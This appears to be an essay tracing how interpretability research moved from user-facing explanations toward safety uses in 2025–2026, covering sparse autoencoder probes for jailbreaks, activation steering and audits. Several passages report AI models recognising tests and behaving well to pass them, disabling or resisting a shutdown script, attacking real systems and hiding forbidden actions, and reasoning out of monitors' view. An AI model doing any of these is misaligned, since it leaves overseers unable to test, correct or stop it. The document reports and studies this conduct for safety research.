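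At least one display of a network's activations has helped people understand a chatbot's behavior and made them more cautious. It may have succeeded because it showed people what they were trying to judge. With the multipliers in Microsoft's apartment experiments, people had to work out for themselves when the model would fail. The result concerns predicting behavior in a short conversation. It doesn't show that people understood the computation behind that behavior or would make better decisions with the display over months of use.

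Most other studies address different questions. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that generates several versions of a text, finds the main ways the model's activations differ between them, and turns these differences into sliders for style. A study with 16 people compared the sliders with written prompts on effort, control, exploration and preference. These measures suit a writing tool, but someone can use a slider well without knowing anything about the network. According to *From Attribution to Action* (2026), tests of steering with people remain limited. The most comprehensive one it cites, with 190 participants, tested whether readers noticed the emotion that researchers had added to a model's text.

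Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) reviewed interfaces to models' internals in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* and found that most serve expert auditors and few serve ordinary users. They want designers to treat a network's representations as "an interaction material", which resembles PAIR's description of AI as a material to design with. Catherine Yeh had worked with Viégas and Wattenberg on the chatbot dashboard, so the idea may have come from them, but designers often talk about technology this way.

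Huang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier explanation tools often did little to stop people from relying too much on AI. They argue that the timing and form of an explanation matter. Explanations work particularly well when users ask for them or when a system does something unexpected. People also rely less on an AI when the design makes them think before accepting its answer. Huang and colleagues recommend showing a little information at first, with more on request, and letting users test their own guesses about the model. Users did this when they changed their gender or income on the dashboard to see what would happen.

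## Company teams judge interpretability by its use, 2025–2026

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company wanted interpretability methods that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei compared the goal to a brain scan. A company would examine a model for weaknesses such as a tendency to lie or seek power, adjust its training, and scan it again. He thought behavior alone was poor evidence of deception, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. Developers would also have to use the scan sparingly, because training a model until the scan found no problems might only teach it to pass the scan.

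Amodei expected a reliable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but thought that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The essay's best practical evidence was an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams looked for it. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but this doesn't show that they needed the tools. Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the exercise, has acknowledged that simply searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative.

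### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

A few weeks before the essay, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published discouraging results for sparse autoencoders, one of the advances that had made Amodei hopeful. The team had invested heavily in the method, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the method's output against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already help with something, so the team tested them on recognizing harmful requests to a chatbot.

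They trained the detectors on activations from Gemma 2, an open Google model, using 4,046 examples. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, extra text meant to trick the model into complying. Other requests looked harmful but weren't, because an added instruction asked only for something like a word count. The main test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training data.

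An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations. The team expected a probe limited to a few autoencoder features to work better on new jailbreaks, because it would have fewer chances to learn coincidences in the training data. They scored each detector by how often it rated a harmful request above a harmless one. For example, a detector that rates two harmful requests 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.1, puts three of the four harmful-harmless pairs in the right order and scores 0.75.

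The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on new ones. The best single autoencoder feature did worse, though it sometimes came close. Probes that used five or more autoencoder features were nearly perfect on familiar requests but did less well on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, its score fell by 0.048 on new requests and by less than 0.002 on familiar ones.

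The features did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of examples seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this difference before the main comparison. That made the test slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions on a wide range of data sets and found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting poor data. They wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted autoencoders to win, but apparent improvements kept vanishing once they found a strong rival method. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not independent. A separate group, Korznikov, Galichin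 and colleagues (2026), built artificial data with known features, of which autoencoders recovered only 9%, as they reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

Marks disagreed with DeepMind's interpretation of the experiment. Marks argued that even a perfect list of a model's features might not produce probes that work better on new data, so the result is weak evidence about whether autoencoders find the right features. Marks thinks interpretability is most useful where data can't separate two explanations, a case DeepMind's experiment didn't test. For example, a model might output the answer it represents as correct or the answer it predicts the user will consider correct, and the two are the same whenever the user is right.

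The team called the probe results disheartening but said they were not enough to justify a change of direction. It was more troubled that researchers had found so few tasks where autoencoders clearly beat simpler methods. It stopped treating autoencoder research as a priority but still recommended autoencoders for investigating puzzling behavior.

### DeepMind gives up on complete reverse-engineering

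On December 1, 2025, the team announced a larger change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would instead work on problems that mattered for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin describes the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

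A project would now need a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward a more distant goal. The main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing tests for misbehavior on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. It had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action so that it would pass. Jack Lindsey's team compared the activations for two contrasting prompts to find a direction related to being tested, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

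Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this direction, which came from a single pair of prompts. Nanda's team also cautioned that the direction might contain something related to misbehavior itself, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behavior instead of revealing it. They didn't think this had happened, but said researchers should check for it.

In another example, DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without using its activations, and found that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Researchers elsewhere later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given this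 instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

Nanda's team said it made the change mainly because models had started to show behavior worth investigating, such as recognizing tests and scheming, and because complete reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress. Autoencoders still left large errors, and most existing techniques struggled with models that reason at length and use tools. The team denied that it was trying to prove its worth to Google, saying it had a lot of freedom to choose its work. This is the team's own account, but the example of a rival company's model at least suggests that product needs weren't the main concern.

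The team also began to count as relevant any research that either uses a model's internals or aims to understand the model. That covers steering Claude away from noticing tests, which uses its internals but explains little, and explaining Gemini's behavior just by reading its reasoning. Nanda and colleagues said that much of this work was no longer mechanistic interpretability, and that the label didn't matter.

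### Anthropic turns to misbehavior that models don't mention

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

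One reason was that developers were losing a simpler way to monitor their models. They often catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wanted monitors that read activations.

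The other reasons came from the company's experience with real models. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and the company had to explain the causes to the public. Lindsey also wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well, often changes their behavior only in narrow contexts. The team hoped to learn to predict its effects.

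Anthropic had already published a method suited to this work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced an autoencoder's long list of features with ordinary sentences. One copy of a language model describes an activation, and a second copy tries to recreate the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recreated activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original.

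This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. But the descriptions were readable and became more informative as training went on. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used them to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and checked these findings with other methods.

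PAIR's Patchscopes had also used a language model to describe activations in words. Adam Pearce is an author of both papers, so he could have brought the idea from one to the other. But the training method is different, the later paper has 20 authors, and the author list doesn't show who suggested the approach.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations whose staff would examine its safety work from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research and METR are known for testing models for dangerous behavior and abilities. Transluce makes software for understanding what AI agents do, and Goodfire is an interpretability startup.

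Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project. Transluce staff were to review OpenAI's alignment tests and judge how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). These tests measure behavior, so reviewing them need not involve looking at a model's activations. Hiring an organization with interpretability expertise therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI has adopted interpretability as a safety check.

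The assessors can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) made the same criticism but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

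Goodfire's independence is open to question. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had studied curve detectors at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire. A company that OpenAI might buy has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. OpenAI's rules for the program cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but the talks create a more direct conflict than an assessor's usual wish to be invited back.

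### The old test and the new one

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations from a small number of features. It later admitted that it didn't know what a given amount of error meant for anyone trying to use the results. This concern closely resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 point that a formal measure makes most sense once experiments with people have shown that it matters.

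The remedies differ, though, in whether a person has to understand an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding kind of test has real users do a real task with the help of an explanation. DeepMind's experiment used a real task, recognizing harmful requests, but it had no users. A program turned activations into a score without anyone having to understand them. A direction that stops Claude from noticing that it is being tested can likewise succeed even if no one can say exactly what the direction represents.

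The new criterion is also stricter because it requires a comparison with other methods. Most of the earlier user studies compared people who had an explanation with people who didn't. DeepMind's team also wants to know whether a method that takes less effort would have worked as well, including one that ignores the model's internals. By that standard, a display that helps people predict a chatbot's behavior would have little value if they could learn as much by asking the chatbot a few questions.

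The exercises in which safety researchers look for a hidden fault come closest to satisfying both criteria, because the researchers have to reach a correct conclusion about a model. But they are specialists who know their tools well and may have built them. Google's SMILY project had instead studied pathologists, who knew a lot about tissue and didn't need to know how the search tool worked.

Expertise doesn't remove the problems that the older studies found. Most of the data scientists in Kaur's experiment overlooked planted errors or explained them away, and an auditor could do the same with a fluent but false description of an activation. People looking for a hidden fault also know that one exists. In the 2022 experiment that Kim helped run, concept vectors helped only people the researchers had warned, but an auditor of a new commercial model gets no warning.

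The user of an interpretability method is sometimes an AI agent. Fraser-Taliente's team tested its method on a benchmark in which agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the written descriptions did better than agents without them. This is a fair test of whether the descriptions contain useful information, but it can't show whether a human auditor would read them correctly.

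### Who the strategy documents credit

The history of mechanistic interpretability in Amodei's essay starts with Chris Olah and doesn't mention human-computer interaction. Amodei mentions people affected by AI when he notes that lenders must be able to explain mortgage decisions, but his main argument is about deception, misuse and loss of control. Martin Wattenberg is one of four people he thanks by name for comments on drafts.

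In DeepMind's post, Nanda's team gives a more specific acknowledgment, listing Been Kim among nine people who made its points earlier and "influenced our thinking". The statement dates from the time of the work, but the team doesn't specify which points came from Kim, and several of the others are known for their work on AI safety. Kim had also been writing with Nanda that year, so the influence may have come from their discussions rather than the 2017 paper. The team separately thanks Wattenberg for feedback on a draft.

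By then, Wattenberg regularly worked with the safety researchers. He co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) with Nanda, Lindsey and others.

The reasons in these documents are mostly about safety and the failure of earlier methods. Lindsey cites hidden reasoning and real incidents, which would have given Anthropic reason to change its priorities even if nobody had tested an explanation on a user. DeepMind's team drew on its own failed experiments. Kim's influence may have helped the team interpret those failures, but the post doesn't suggest that user studies prompted the change.

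### The case for basic research

The first objection in the comments on DeepMind's post was that asking researchers to plan for impact steers them away from important discoveries. The commenter wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Nanda's team accepted that this might be true and said its members disagreed about how much basic research to do. The team still thought the field did too much basic research, because researchers enjoy it. It recommended exploring a subject for a limited period, ideally two weeks, and then finding a task to test whether the findings were real.

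DeepMind's favorite example, a way to stop Claude from recognizing tests, supports the objection to some extent. Lindsey's group found the method, and Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. His group prefers to experiment freely with an interesting behavior until it works out what is going on. The method also depends on an earlier discovery with no immediate use, that networks often represent concepts as directions. Nanda's team replied that Lindsey's group is unusually good at such work and that most researchers shouldn't expect the same results.

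A proxy task can also reward the wrong thing. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It could do very well on a test made up of such cases but miss a model that deceives people more carefully. Researchers who understood how models represent lies would be more likely to notice this weakness before the detector failed in use.

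Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether their autoencoders failed because they had missed the concept of harmful intent or because the model had no single concept of that kind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes a more radical explanation, that the networks researchers trained autoencoders to untangle were never very tangled. He attributes the famous neurons with several unrelated meanings to ordinary causes, including flaws in the design of InceptionV1. He reports that with an improved design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

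Cammarata presents his idea as a working hypothesis. If he is right, the field misread some of its earliest evidence and so spent years on a method it didn't need, a mistake that only basic research could have corrected. His idea relies on judgments about what individual neurons mean, and Google's study of BERT showed how easily people see patterns that don't hold up on other data.

Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), tested individual neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons could steer open models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behavior, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A team that judged neurons only on detecting harmful text might have dropped them, as DeepMind largely dropped autoencoders, without learning whether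 Cammarata's account of networks is correct.
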